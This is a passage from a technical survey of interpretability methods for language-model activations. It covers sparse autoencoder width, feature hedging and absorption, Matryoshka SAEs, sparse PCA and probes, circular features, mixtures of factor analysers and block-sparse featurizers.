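| Equally often with and without the first | The first feature alone |
| 20% of the time with the first, never without it | The first feature plus some of the second |
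| 20% with the first, 10% without | The same mixture under a weak L1 penalty, the first feature alone under a strong one |
| 10% with the first, 20% without | The first feature minus some of the second, whatever the penalty |

In the last two cases, the SAE recovered both features when it had two latents. Widening the dictionary to include a latent for every feature therefore prevents hedging in these cases.

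To look for hedging in a language model, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE, added 64 new latents and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training the original SAE on the same text. If an old latent's vector had included part of a feature that now had its own latent, it should have lost some of the new latent's direction. They measured the size of this change and subtracted the change expected for random directions. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, this score was much higher for SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest SAE they tested. L0 and the choice of layer had much smaller effects.

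In one case, a single latent was added to an SAE with 8,192. The new latent fired on links to style sheets in web pages. The old latent that lost most of this direction fired on "rel", which fits the explanation well, since web pages use that attribute to link to style sheets and other files. But the score only measures how much the old vectors change, not how much the mixing had misled anyone who used them.

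### Splitting and absorption

As the width grows, one latent for a broad concept is often replaced by several for narrower ones, which is called *feature splitting*. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) cite an early example in which a latent for base64 (a way of writing data as text) became three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded plain text. Such splitting is mostly harmless, since someone who wants the broad concept can find all three latents and combine them.

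Splitting does more harm when it is incomplete. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this using the task of naming a word's first letter, because the answers are easy to check. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts with worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and recorded its activations on the word to be classified. They trained a linear classifier for each letter and found the SAE latent that best matched it. The SAEs, from Google DeepMind's public Gemma Scope collection, had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

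None of the SAEs did as well as the classifiers. In layer 3, one latent appeared to represent "starts with S" and had an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on "short", while a latent for "short" and its variants did. This second latent's vector had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the classifier's S direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S". Setting it to zero made the model much less confident in the letter S. When the researchers removed the S direction from the latent's vector beforehand, setting the latent to zero no longer had a significant effect. So the model was getting the first letter of "short" from the latent for the whole word.

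This is *feature absorption*, in which a latent seems to represent a general concept but fails to fire in particular cases, where a more specific latent represents the general concept as well. Someone who looked only at the texts on which the S latent fires most strongly would miss these failures.

The pressure for sparsity causes this. Suppose that "short" makes up 10% of the tokens that start with S. An SAE with separate latents for the letter and the word uses one of them on 90% of these tokens and both on 10%, so the average L0 is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1. The SAE can instead add "starts with S" to the dictionary vector for "short" and stop the S latent from firing on that word. It then uses one latent on each of these tokens, which lowers the average L0 to 1.0 without making the reconstruction worse.

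Chanin and colleagues also prove that training can move gradually from one solution to the other. Let δ be the degree of absorption, from 0 to 1. The S latent reads with "starts with S" − δ × "short", and the word latent writes "short" + δ × "starts with S". The reconstruction is perfect for every δ, and the coefficients add up to 1.1 − 0.1δ on average, so an L1 penalty pushes δ up until absorption is complete. In the proof, the word latent's dictionary vector grows longer as δ rises. If we fix its length at 1, its coefficient must grow instead, but the average sum still falls, from 1.1 to about 1.04.

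Unlike hedging, absorption can occur when the dictionary has exactly the right number of latents. Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features, and it recovered all four when they were independent. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, the first feature's latent absorbed the second feature. Absorption was weaker but still occurred when the second feature accompanied the first 95% of the time rather than always. It occurred with both BatchTopK and an L1 penalty.

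Absorption becomes more common as dictionaries get wider, because more specific cases get their own latents. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. An SAE with 300 latents had one for female words, including "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent.

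### Why changing width or sparsity doesn't cure it

To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the linear classifier got right but that activated none of the SAE's main latents for the letter. They counted a case only if one other latent had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the classifier's direction. This method probably underestimates absorption, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorption or the main latent activates weakly. It also stops working after layer 17, because the model has by then copied the first letter to the position where it will give its answer.

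They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including some they had trained themselves on other models. It was more common in wider SAEs and in those with a lower L0. A narrower SAE or a higher L0 might therefore reduce absorption, but narrower SAEs are more prone to hedging, and a higher L0 lowered the latents' precision while improving their recall.

In layers 0 to 12, the average F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50, far below the elbow of about 200 that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso later found for layer 5 of the same model. The best L0 also varied between letters, so no single setting suits every latent even for this one task. For rare letters such as Z, the best value was the lowest L0 available.

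### Frequent combinations

Absorption happens only when one feature nearly always accompanies another. *Feature Hedging* cites Till (2024) for the broader concern that an SAE can become sparser by learning a latent for a combination, such as "red triangle", alongside "red" and "triangle". This can happen even with unrelated features if they occur together often enough.

Suppose that 10% of pictures show something red that isn't a triangle, 10% show a triangle that isn't red, 10% show a red triangle and 1% show only stripes. The features "red", "triangle" and "stripes" have perpendicular vectors and strength 1, and the SAE has three latents. If the latents represent these three features, the reconstruction is perfect and the coefficients add up to 0.41 on average. If they represent "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" instead, the coefficients add up to 0.34, because a red triangle needs one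 coefficient of 1.41 rather than two of 1. The average error is then 0.01, since no latent represents the stripes. If we ignore shrinkage, the second dictionary has the lower loss whenever the penalty weight λ is above about 0.15. All three of its latents would look sensible on inspection, with no sign that a feature was missing.

A fourth latent could represent "stripes", but "red triangle" would remain because it still reduces the penalty. If the strengths of "red" and "triangle" vary independently, the SAE can also use extra latents for different mixtures of the two. Widening the dictionary may then add latents for many common mixtures before it adds one for a rare feature.

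Lowering λ would reduce the incentive to learn vectors for combinations of features, but it would also weaken the sparsity penalty that separates features. Another proposal is to penalise dictionary vectors for pointing in similar directions. This would discourage a "red triangle" vector, but it would also push apart the dictionary vectors for features that the model represents with overlapping vectors.

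### Comparing dictionaries of different widths

Leask and colleagues developed a way to tell how much of a wider dictionary is new. They trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and inserted latents from larger SAEs into smaller ones. If the smaller SAE's error falls, the inserted latent has added information. If the error rises, the latent duplicates something the smaller SAE already represents, which the reconstruction then includes twice. In that case, one can replace the smaller SAE's corresponding latents with the new one.

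Testing every combination would take too long, so they used cosine similarity instead, counting a latent as new if its vector had a similarity below 0.7 with every vector in the smaller SAE. By this rule, 657 (43%) of the 1,536 latents in their second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One of these fired on the phrase "make sure", and the most similar vector in the smallest SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. Adding all the new latents to the smallest SAE reduced its error by almost 10%.

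Between SAEs of the same width, 94% of latents had a match, so most of the new latents in these experiments came from the change in width. This may not hold elsewhere. Delisle and Tan's GPT-2 runs matched on only 47% of latents, so anyone comparing widths should also compare two runs at the same width.

The latents that weren't new were often combinations. To break them down, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, a *meta-SAE*, on the dictionary vectors of an SAE with 49,152 latents. The meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and used about four for each vector. It broke down a latent for Albert Einstein into science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Its latents were similar to those of an ordinary SAE of about the same width. Given descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent from five options 73% of the time, compared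 with 20% for guessing.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a complete list of features that can't be divided further. They have strong evidence that small dictionaries are incomplete, because adding latents improved them directly. The evidence that large dictionaries consist of combinations is weaker, since the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the dictionary vectors. Vectors for related concepts may also overlap because the model represents them that way, so a vector we can write as "scientist" plus "Germany" could still be a single feature to the model. And if a concept varies along a curve, an SAE can keep dividing it into smaller pieces without reaching a natural stopping point.

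A layer may also have a true number of features, but ordinary SAEs may be unable to find them. The artificial data used to study absorption had four features, and an SAE with four latents still got two of them wrong. So even if you knew the true number, you couldn't rely on it to set the width.

### Judging widths by the intended task

Leask and colleagues recommend training SAEs of several widths and keeping whichever works best for the task. They tested SAEs of different widths on eight labelled text datasets, using a single latent to recognise each concept. Accuracy rose with width for some datasets and fell for others. In another test, they removed the latents for one concept and checked whether the model's representations of other concepts stayed intact. Wider SAEs generally did worse, though not every increase in width made the result worse.

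Bussmann and colleagues found something similar on Gemma-2-2B with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Several standard kinds of SAE got worse on such tests as they grew, even though wider SAEs reconstruct activations better. In the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues tried to make the model name a different letter by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the latent for another letter. This worked better with the narrower Gemma Scope SAEs.

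This is the most reliable way to choose a width, because it measures what one wants. For a detector, the test should include cases where the latent ought to fire, so that absorption shows up as low recall. But the method requires labelled examples, a training run for each width and often a new search for L0 at each width. Public collections such as Gemma Scope remove the need for training, but only for the models and widths they cover. The result also applies only to the concepts in the test, since an SAE that has an excellent latent for French may have none for a rarer concept.

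### Description length

A more general criterion is the *minimum description length* principle, which selects the model that minimises the total number of bits needed to record the model and the data. *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning* (2011) uses it to set the sparsity and the number of dictionary vectors.

For example, suppose an SAE has a dictionary of 16,384 latents and uses 40 for each token. Identifying each latent takes 14 bits. If we record each coefficient with 8 bits, the code for each token takes 40 × (14 + 8) = 880 bits. Doubling the dictionary's width adds one bit per identification, for a total of 920. The wider dictionary is therefore worth having only if it uses at most 38 latents per token, or if its smaller reconstruction errors take at least 40 fewer bits per token to record. The dictionary itself adds little. With 768 dimensions and 8 bits per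 number, the original dictionary takes about 100 million bits, or a third of a bit per token when spread over 300 million tokens.

Unlike reconstruction error and L0, this penalises splitting. In principle it rules out a dictionary with a separate vector for every activation, since that would be as long as the data. But it doesn't prevent absorption. A "short" latent that absorbs "starts with S" saves 22 bits every time the word appears. A better code could remove this advantage by using the fact that "starts with S" always accompanies "short", so that the letter needs almost no extra bits.

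The answer therefore depends on the choice of code and on how precisely one records the coefficients and errors. The 2011 paper treats this as a problem of choosing a suitable probability model for the data. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) supports the general approach with a test on small photographs. Its method reconstructed them better than an L1 penalty did, and used sparser codes and fewer dictionary vectors. This is encouraging, but photographs are very different from a language model's activations. For SAEs, description length is best used to compare a few widths that already work on the intended task.

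### Nested dictionaries

A *Matryoshka SAE*, named after Russian nesting dolls, is trained at several widths at once. Bussmann and colleagues' main experiment used a dictionary of 65,536 latents. The SAE reconstructed each activation using only the first 2,048 latents, then the first 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720, and finally all of them. The loss is the sum of the five squared errors. Because the first latents contribute to every reconstruction, they tend to represent common, general concepts, while later latents tend to represent more specific ones.

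This discourages absorption. Suppose the "starts with S" latent is among the first 2,048 and the "short" latent comes later. If the S latent didn't fire on the word "short", the smallest dictionary would have no latent to represent the word's first letter, and its error would rise.

Bussmann and colleagues compared this design with a standard BatchTopK SAE on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40.

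| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

The Matryoshka SAE was also better at isolating concepts, and it mostly improved or stayed level as its width increased. Nested SAEs showed the same trade-off on the artificial data in *SynthSAEBench*.

The weakness of nested dictionaries is that they hedge, because each inner level is a narrow SAE. In the "short" example, an inner level with a latent for the letter but none for the word has its lowest error when the letter's vector leans about 6° towards "short". Absorption subtracts some of "short" from the latent's reading vector, and *Feature Hedging* points out that hedging pushes that vector in the opposite direction. The two errors can therefore cancel if the inner levels have the right weight in the loss.

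This worked almost perfectly on artificial data with one general feature and three equally common specific ones. When the specific features had different frequencies, no single weight suited all three. On Gemma, the researchers gave each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one. This weighting beat both a standard SAE and an equally weighted Matryoshka SAE on several tests, including recognising a concept from one latent. But on a test of removing misleading associations, higher weights for the inner levels did better, and the researchers couldn't fully explain why.

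*Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nesting encourages the first latents to stay general but doesn't guarantee that another training run, or a run with a different L0, will find the same ones. A Matryoshka SAE is still the best default for someone who needs both broad and narrow concepts. They have to choose the sizes of the levels, but choosing these badly does less harm than choosing a single width badly.

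The saving in compute is modest. Bussmann and colleagues found that training with five levels took about 50% longer than training a standard SAE of the full width. If training time is proportional to width, training five separate SAEs of the same sizes would take about 80% longer than training the largest alone.

### Working within a budget

In a layer with 768 dimensions, the reading and writing vectors of 98,304 latents contain about 151 million parameters. If compute per token is proportional to the number of latents, doubling that number halves the number of tokens one can train on with a fixed compute budget. This is a particular problem for rare features. A feature that occurs on one token in a million appears about 300 times in 300 million tokens, but only about 150 times in 150 million.

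Leask and colleagues trained each of their GPT-2 SAEs on 300 million tokens, so comparing the SAEs' errors shows the effect of extra width for a fixed amount of data. The average L0 was between 35 and 44.

| Latents | Mean squared error | Change from the previous width |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | |
| 1,536 | 2.22 | −18% |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | −15% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | −14% |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | −10% |
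| 24,576 | 1.33 | −9% |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | −9% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | −6% |

Each doubling of the number of vectors reduces the error by less than the last and takes more compute, but the error never levels off, so there is no obvious place to stop. Part of each improvement comes from splitting and combining features that the narrower SAE already represented.

A reasonable starting point is a few times as many latents as the layer has dimensions. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions, hedging was worst at 4,096 latents or fewer, which is less than twice the number of dimensions. From that starting point, it makes sense to double the number of latents only while results on the intended task keep improving.

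If only a few latents matter, the test for hedging can also check whether the dictionary is wide enough for them. The test involves adding a small number of latents to the trained SAE, continuing training with and without them, and comparing how much the vectors of the latents that matter change. If these vectors change much more with the new latents, they had probably absorbed parts of features missing from the dictionary. The test takes a fair amount of compute, since Chanin and colleagues trained both versions on another 250 million tokens, as many as they had used to train the original SAE.

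## Limiting the neurons in a vector, or grouping vectors into subspaces

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) limits the number of vectors used for each activation. One can instead limit the number of neurons in each vector. If the network stores a concept in only a few neurons, this ties the concept to those neurons. Another option is to sort the vectors into small groups and limit the number of groups used for each input, which suits concepts that need more than one dimension.

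### Sparse PCA

An ordinary principal component usually involves every neuron in the layer. Sparse PCA looks for the direction of greatest variance among those that involve only a few. If S is the covariance matrix of the activations, the task is to

maximise vᵀSv, where v has length 1 and at most s non-zero entries

If we knew which s neurons to use, we could delete the other rows and columns of S and take the top eigenvector of what remains. But there are about 3.6 × 10²⁹ ways to choose 10 neurons from 4,096. The problem is NP-hard, so unless P = NP (which few computer scientists expect), no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of neurons. *On the Worst-Case Approximability of Sparse PCA* (2015) proves that even getting within some small fixed percentage of the greatest variance is NP-hard.

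The problem gets easier if the activations span only a few dimensions. For any fixed number of dimensions, *Sparse PCA on fixed-rank matrices* (2022) gives an exact algorithm that runs in polynomial time. The algorithm also works for several components if they share no neurons. But *Sparse PCA with Overlapping Supports* (2026) shows that the problem is NP-hard, even in two dimensions, for two components that may share some neurons and each have their own limit on the number of neurons. In that case, a fast algorithm can still get as close to the best answer as one likes. Real activations usually span all of a layer's dimensions, so one would have to discard most of the principal components before using either result.

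In practice, people settle for a good answer. The crudest method is to run ordinary PCA and set the small entries to zero. The best-known alternative dates from 2006 and comes from Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani, in *Sparse Principal Component Analysis*, who rewrite PCA as a regression problem. For one component, it chooses two vectors, α and β, to minimise

Σ ‖a − (βᵀa)α‖² + λ₁ × (sum of the absolute values in β) + λ₂ × (sum of the squares in β)

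The first sum runs over the centred activations a, and α has length 1. The dot product of β with an activation gives a single number, and multiplying α by that number turns it back into an activation. If λ₁ is zero, β points along PC1. Raising λ₁ sets more of β's entries to exactly zero. The algorithm alternates between solving for β with α fixed and solving for α with β fixed. The λ₂ term helps when neurons are strongly correlated, because an L1 penalty alone tends to keep one neuron from such a group and drop the rest.

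The method became popular well before anyone understood how reliable it was. Sixteen years later, Zhang, Yang and Xue (2022) noted in *Theoretical Guarantees for Sparse Principal Component Analysis based on the Elastic Net* that the method's theoretical guarantees were still unknown, and set out to provide some.

Sparse PCA often explains far less variance than PCA, according to *A New Basis for Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (2020). Most versions find one component, subtract its contribution from the data and repeat, which means there are more settings to tune and the components are no longer perpendicular.

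### How much the limit distorts a vector

Limiting the number of neurons in a concept vector changes its direction more when the concept is spread evenly over many neurons. If we keep only the two largest entries of the vector (0.70, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10), the result has a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the original. If we keep only four entries of a vector with sixteen equal entries of 0.25, the similarity is 0.50.

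In general, the similarity is the square root of the share of squared length that we keep. That share is 0.98 for the concentrated vector and 4/16 for the spread-out one. The truncated spread-out vector would be a poor choice for steering, since three quarters of its squared length lies in directions unrelated to the concept.

Keeping only a vector's largest entries does less harm when the vector is used to read a concept. Suppose the concept is present in half the inputs, always at strength 1, and other features add independent random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to each neuron. The best classifier that uses only the largest entries then has the following accuracy.

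| Neurons used | (0.70, 0.70, 0.10, 0.10) | Sixteen equal entries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 69% |
| 2 | 98% | 76% |
| 4 | 98% | 84% |
| 16 | – | 98% |

Both concepts are equally easy to read from the whole layer, but they differ in how quickly accuracy rises with the number of neurons used. One can measure this difference in a real network.

### Sparse probes

A *probe* is a classifier that predicts a labelled concept from a network's activations, and a *sparse probe* is limited to k neurons. Training one requires examples with and without the concept. A quick way to choose the neurons is to rank them by how much their average activation differs between the two sets and keep the top k. We then fit a linear classifier to those neurons. Repeating this for k = 1, 2, 4 and so on gives a curve like the columns above. Unlike sparse PCA, this method requires labels, but the concept doesn't have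 to account for much variance.

In the best-known study, *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee and colleagues probed for over 100 features in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Early layers tended to represent features with combinations of polysemantic neurons, which is consistent with superposition. Middle layers contained neurons that seemed dedicated to a single higher-level context. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, though the trend differed between features.

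A high score with k = 1 doesn't prove that a neuron has only one meaning. In the three-neuron layer with "car" and "cat", the first neuron responds to both. If the examples are cars and empty landscapes, a probe on this neuron will detect cars perfectly. The examples without the concept therefore need to include whatever else the neuron responds to. More recent studies mostly apply the same test to SAE latents instead of neurons, as in the tests of L0 and width described earlier, and they have the same weakness.

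### Where the axes mean something

Counting the neurons in a vector makes sense only if the neurons are special, as they are in a layer that applies a non-linear function to each number separately. ReLU, for instance, turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). But if we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. The result depends on which axes we use, so training can favour features that line up with the neurons.

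In the residual stream, by contrast, the number of non-zero entries in a concept vector isn't a property of what the model computes. The stream is a running total, which each layer of a transformer reads by multiplying it by matrices and then updates by adding its own output. Suppose we rotate every activation in the stream and adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it to cancel the rotation. Apart from some details of the normalisation steps, every layer then does the same calculation as before and the model gives the same output, but a concept vector that had one non-zero entry may now have thousands.

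A concept vector will probably look like a random direction unless it has a reason to line up with the axes. In a large layer, the largest 10% of a random vector's entries hold about 44% of its squared length, so keeping only those gives a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.66 to the original. Keeping the largest 1% gives 0.29. Sparse PCA is also likely to return the few dimensions whose enormous values dominate PC1 in many models, because it favours high variance in few neurons.

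*From Directions to Regions* (Shafran, Ronen and colleagues, 2026) compares two methods for changing a model's answer, for example about which continent a place is on, using the residual streams of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. One method learned which coordinates to replace, and the other learned a subspace that could lie at any angle to the axes. The subspace method did better on all eight tests, by 3 to 17 percentage points. We would expect this if the concepts don't line up with the axes, but the subspace method may also have done better because it is more flexible.

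### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts don't fit on any single line. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) studied days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. Sunday and Monday are neighbours on the circle, though they would be at opposite ends of a line. Moving two days later is the same rotation from any starting day.

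A feature that takes up two dimensions may be two separate features. Engels and colleagues call it *reducible* if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are either statistically independent or never present together. Latitude and longitude could be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds, each with its own direction, are an example of parts that never occur together. The circle is *irreducible* because its two coordinates constrain each other however the axes are rotated. For example, if one is 1, the other must be 0.

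Real activations rarely satisfy such definitions exactly, so they scored how close each candidate came. For every rotation, they measured how much one coordinate reveals about the other, and kept the lowest value. They also searched for the narrow band that contains the most points, since a feature made of parts that never occur together has many points with a coordinate near zero. To find candidates, they grouped SAE latents whose dictionary vectors had high cosine similarity and reconstructed the activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, this gave circles for weekdays, months and the years of the twentieth century, which ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000 groups.

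The circles usually appeared on the second and third principal components of a group's reconstructions. The first component was the feature's overall strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

To find out whether models use the circles, the researchers gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly, and Llama answered 29. The researchers then moved the activation for the starting day to another day's position on the circle, and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. Moving the activation to other points in the plane showed that the angle determines the answer. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but got only 8 of 49 right, so having a circle doesn't guarantee that a model can do arithmetic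 with it.

It remains unclear how common such features are. Engels and colleagues found few others that they could interpret, and couldn't tell whether this was because of their method or because there aren't many.

### How an SAE covers a circle

Two vectors are enough to describe a circle if their coefficients can be negative, but an SAE's coefficients can't be. The sparsity limit also discourages this solution, because most points on the circle need both vectors. If seven latents each point at a different day of the week, each day needs only one latent. If activations also fall elsewhere on the circle, as "very late on Monday" falls between Monday and Tuesday in Mistral, using one of the seven latents at a time leaves an average of 6.4% of the squared length unexplained. Fourteen latents leave 1.7% and 28 leave 0.4%. Each doubling cuts the error to about a quarter, so a wider dictionary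 can always reduce it further by placing more latents on the same circle.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish three ways an SAE can represent a *manifold*, which here means a curve or curved surface on which a concept's activations lie. In *capture*, a small fixed set of latents spans the whole manifold and fires together for every point on it. In *shattering*, each latent covers its own piece. In *dilution*, many latents cover overlapping pieces. On artificial data in which each activation was a sum of points from known manifolds, a TopK SAE came closest to capture when K was about 4, and higher values led to dilution.

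They then trained five kinds of SAE on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and counted how many latents it took to reconstruct known shapes such as weekdays, colours and temperatures. The reconstructions kept improving well past the number of dimensions each shape occupies, so these SAEs were in the dilution regime. Most SAEs represented calendar years with some latents for the decade and others for the last digit, each of which fired on one year in ten. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a post by Goodfire, the interpretability company behind the study, gives the example of temperature, where one latent fires for cold weather and another for extreme heat. Those labels are accurate, but they don't show that the model represents temperature on a continuous scale.

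Researchers can try to regroup the pieces after training. Grouping latents by cosine similarity works for the weekday circle if each latent points at one day, since neighbouring days have a similarity of 0.62. It fails if the latents span the shape with perpendicular vectors. Bhalla and colleagues compared this method with statistics on which latents fire together. One of these was the Ising model, which estimates whether one latent firing makes another more or less likely to fire, after accounting for the rest. A negative link is also informative, because latents for different pieces of one circle rarely fire together. The firing statistics separated colours, days and temperatures much better than cosine similarity, although the test used only three latents for each concept. Bhalla and colleagues call regrouping after training a workaround.

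### Mixtures of factor analysers

The alternative is to look for subspaces from the start. Shafran and colleagues do this with a *mixture of factor analysers* (MFA), a statistical model from the 1990s. It resembles k-means clustering followed by a separate PCA in every cluster. Each region k has a centre μₖ and a few local directions, the columns of a matrix Wₖ. The model assumes that an activation x in that region is

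x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise

where z holds the coordinates along the local directions. If πₖ is the share of activations that belong to region k, training minimises the average of

−log Σₖ πₖ N(x; μₖ, WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ)

N is the Gaussian density with the given mean and covariance, and Ψ holds the variance of the noise in each dimension. The loss is low when the model gives a high probability density to activations that occur. The loss has no sparsity penalty, but the codes are sparse because most activations fit one region much better than the others.

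Rotating the columns of Wₖ leaves WₖWₖᵀ unchanged, so we can interpret the subspace they span but not the individual columns. PCA has a similar weakness when components have equal variance, but here it affects every region.

Shafran and colleagues trained MFAs with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions and ten local directions each, on 100 million activations from each of four layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. Some regions were narrow, such as one in Llama centred on the word "National", whose local directions separated sports leagues from committees and historic registers. Others were broad, such as one for film genres. Adding regions made them narrower on average, much more so in Gemma than in Llama. Larger concepts covered several regions. When a language model compared 670 regions with their three nearest neighbours, 61% shared a theme with at least one neighbour. Choosing the number of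 regions therefore raises much the same problem as choosing the width of an SAE.

The main test was changing a model's answers. A learned mask selected which parts of each decomposition to replace. The table gives the accuracy for Gemma and then Llama, alongside that of the supervised method that learns a subspace from labelled examples.

| Test | PCA | SAE | MFA | Supervised subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
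| Continent | 70.0 / 74.0 | 71.7 / 70.6 | 85.7 / 81.6 | 84.2 / 81.1 |
| Language | 56.0 / 57.0 | 58.9 / 56.8 | 64.0 / 67.3 | 69.7 / 69.1 |
| Country | 53.0 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 57.6 | 60.0 / 62.8 | 67.7 / 64.1 |
| Multiple choice | 77.9 / 74.3 | 64.9 / 65.6 | 80.2 / 70.5 | 92.0 / 91.7 |

The MFA beat the SAEs on all eight tests and came close to the supervised method on most of the tests about places. Shafran and colleagues fitted the MFAs for these tests on the benchmark's own training examples, which may explain part of the lead. Using only the centres barely changed the scores for continent, language and country in Gemma, but cut the multiple-choice score from 80% to 39%. So the region seems to be enough for facts about a place, while the position of the right answer depends on the local directions. In steering tests, the centres also did better than SAE latents in most settings, but worse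 than prompting the model.

They also report that 96% of an MFA's decomposition was interpretable, weighted by the size of each part, compared with 29% for SAEs. This comparison is less convincing. An MFA splits an activation into only two parts, and human annotators judged the local part by its nearest neighbours. For SAEs, a language model judged dozens of latents from short published descriptions, which may be poor.

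An MFA is also large. With 4,096 dimensions and 32,000 regions, its centres and local directions contain about 1.4 billion numbers, over five times as many as the reading and writing vectors of an SAE with 32,000 latents. It has the same basic limitation as k-means, because it assigns each activation to one region rather than adding concepts together.

### Block-sparse featurizers

A *block-sparse featurizer* (BSF) keeps the addition and changes the unit. Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, a paper from Goodfire, divide the dictionary into blocks of b vectors and minimise

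‖A − ZD‖², with at most k blocks active for each input

Inside an active block, all b coefficients can be non-zero, including negative. The encoder calculates the Euclidean norm of each block's coefficients and keeps the k blocks with the largest norms. Suppose that a block consists of the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and that the weekdays lie on a circle of radius 1. Monday has the coefficients (1, 0) and Tuesday has (0.62, 0.78). Every day's coefficients have norm 1, so the block is equally active on all of them. The norm represents how strongly the concept is present, and the coefficients represent which day it is.

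Fel and colleagues test three versions. The simplest is the one just described. The *Grassmannian* version makes the vectors in each block perpendicular and uses the same vectors for reading and writing. The *group lasso* version replaces the limit of k with a penalty on the lengths, which shrinks the coefficients much as an L1 penalty does. In all three, rotating the vectors inside a block changes nothing, so they run PCA on each block's contributions to choose axes for viewing them.

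On artificial sums of lines, circles, spheres and other shapes, the best-matching BSF block explained 93–97% of the variance in a shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a single SAE latent and 38% for an MFA region. But the test data were sums of low-dimensional shapes, as a BSF assumes, and a single latent can't reconstruct a circle however well the SAE works. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that BSFs still do better when one block is compared with an equally large group of the SAE's best latents.

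Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), of Columbia University, independently tested BSFs in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*. They built 128 features, half of them lines and half curved shapes, with four active in each activation. They gave a Grassmannian BSF and an SAE the same number of parameters, and also tried regrouping the SAE's latents after training. The table gives the average share of variance recovered.

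| Method | Independent features | Correlated features |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, single latents | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| SAE, best regrouping | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| BSF | 0.77 | 0.77 |

So the advantage is real but smaller than the comparison with single latents suggests. The BSF had the right k, twice as many blocks as features and enough dimensions in each block for the largest shape, so one might expect it to score higher than it did.

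The main reason was that some shapes split across two blocks. Jerpelea and Ananthram tried 128, 256 and 512 blocks, and splitting persisted even with exactly one block per feature. When they raised k from 4 to 8, every feature split. Two blocks often started learning the same shape early in training and then specialised in nearly perpendicular parts of it. A rule that stops overlapping blocks from being active together raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 0.77 to 0.90.

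Nobody knows the true shapes in real activations, so Fel and colleagues compare methods by description length. A BSF with 16 of its 8,192 four-vector blocks active uses 64 coefficients, as does an SAE with 64 of its 32,768 latents active. Recording which blocks are active takes about 164 bits, compared with about 664 for the latents. But the SAE's latents don't have to be active in groups, so it may need fewer bits for the reconstruction error. On DINOv3, a vision model, BSFs had the shorter total description at every width and sparsity tested. Blocks of two to four dimensions were best.

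They also gave blocks up to 16 dimensions and measured how many each block used by its *stable rank*, which is the total variance divided by the variance along the largest direction. Variances of 4, 2, 1 and 1, for example, give a stable rank of 2. The average stable rank levelled off at about three. Goodfire concludes that most concepts in vision models have two to four dimensions. This doesn't quite follow, because a block can contain more than one concept, and Jerpelea and Ananthram found blocks that had merged up to three unrelated one-dimensional features. When they mixed blocks of different sizes to prevent this, features settled into blocks of the wrong size early in training and stayed there.

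The best evidence that one block can represent a real concept that SAE latents split up comes from InceptionV1, an older image classifier. It has well-studied neurons that each detect curves at a narrow range of angles. SAE latents cover the angles between those neurons, but each latent still responds to only part of the full range, whereas a single block responded to curves at every angle. In DINOv3, another block tracked the amount of sunlight on each of twelve computer-generated objects as the researchers moved the sun. These cases may not be typical, because when Jerpelea and Ananthram trained BSFs on DINOv3 and a second vision model, most of the features they tested were split among several blocks.

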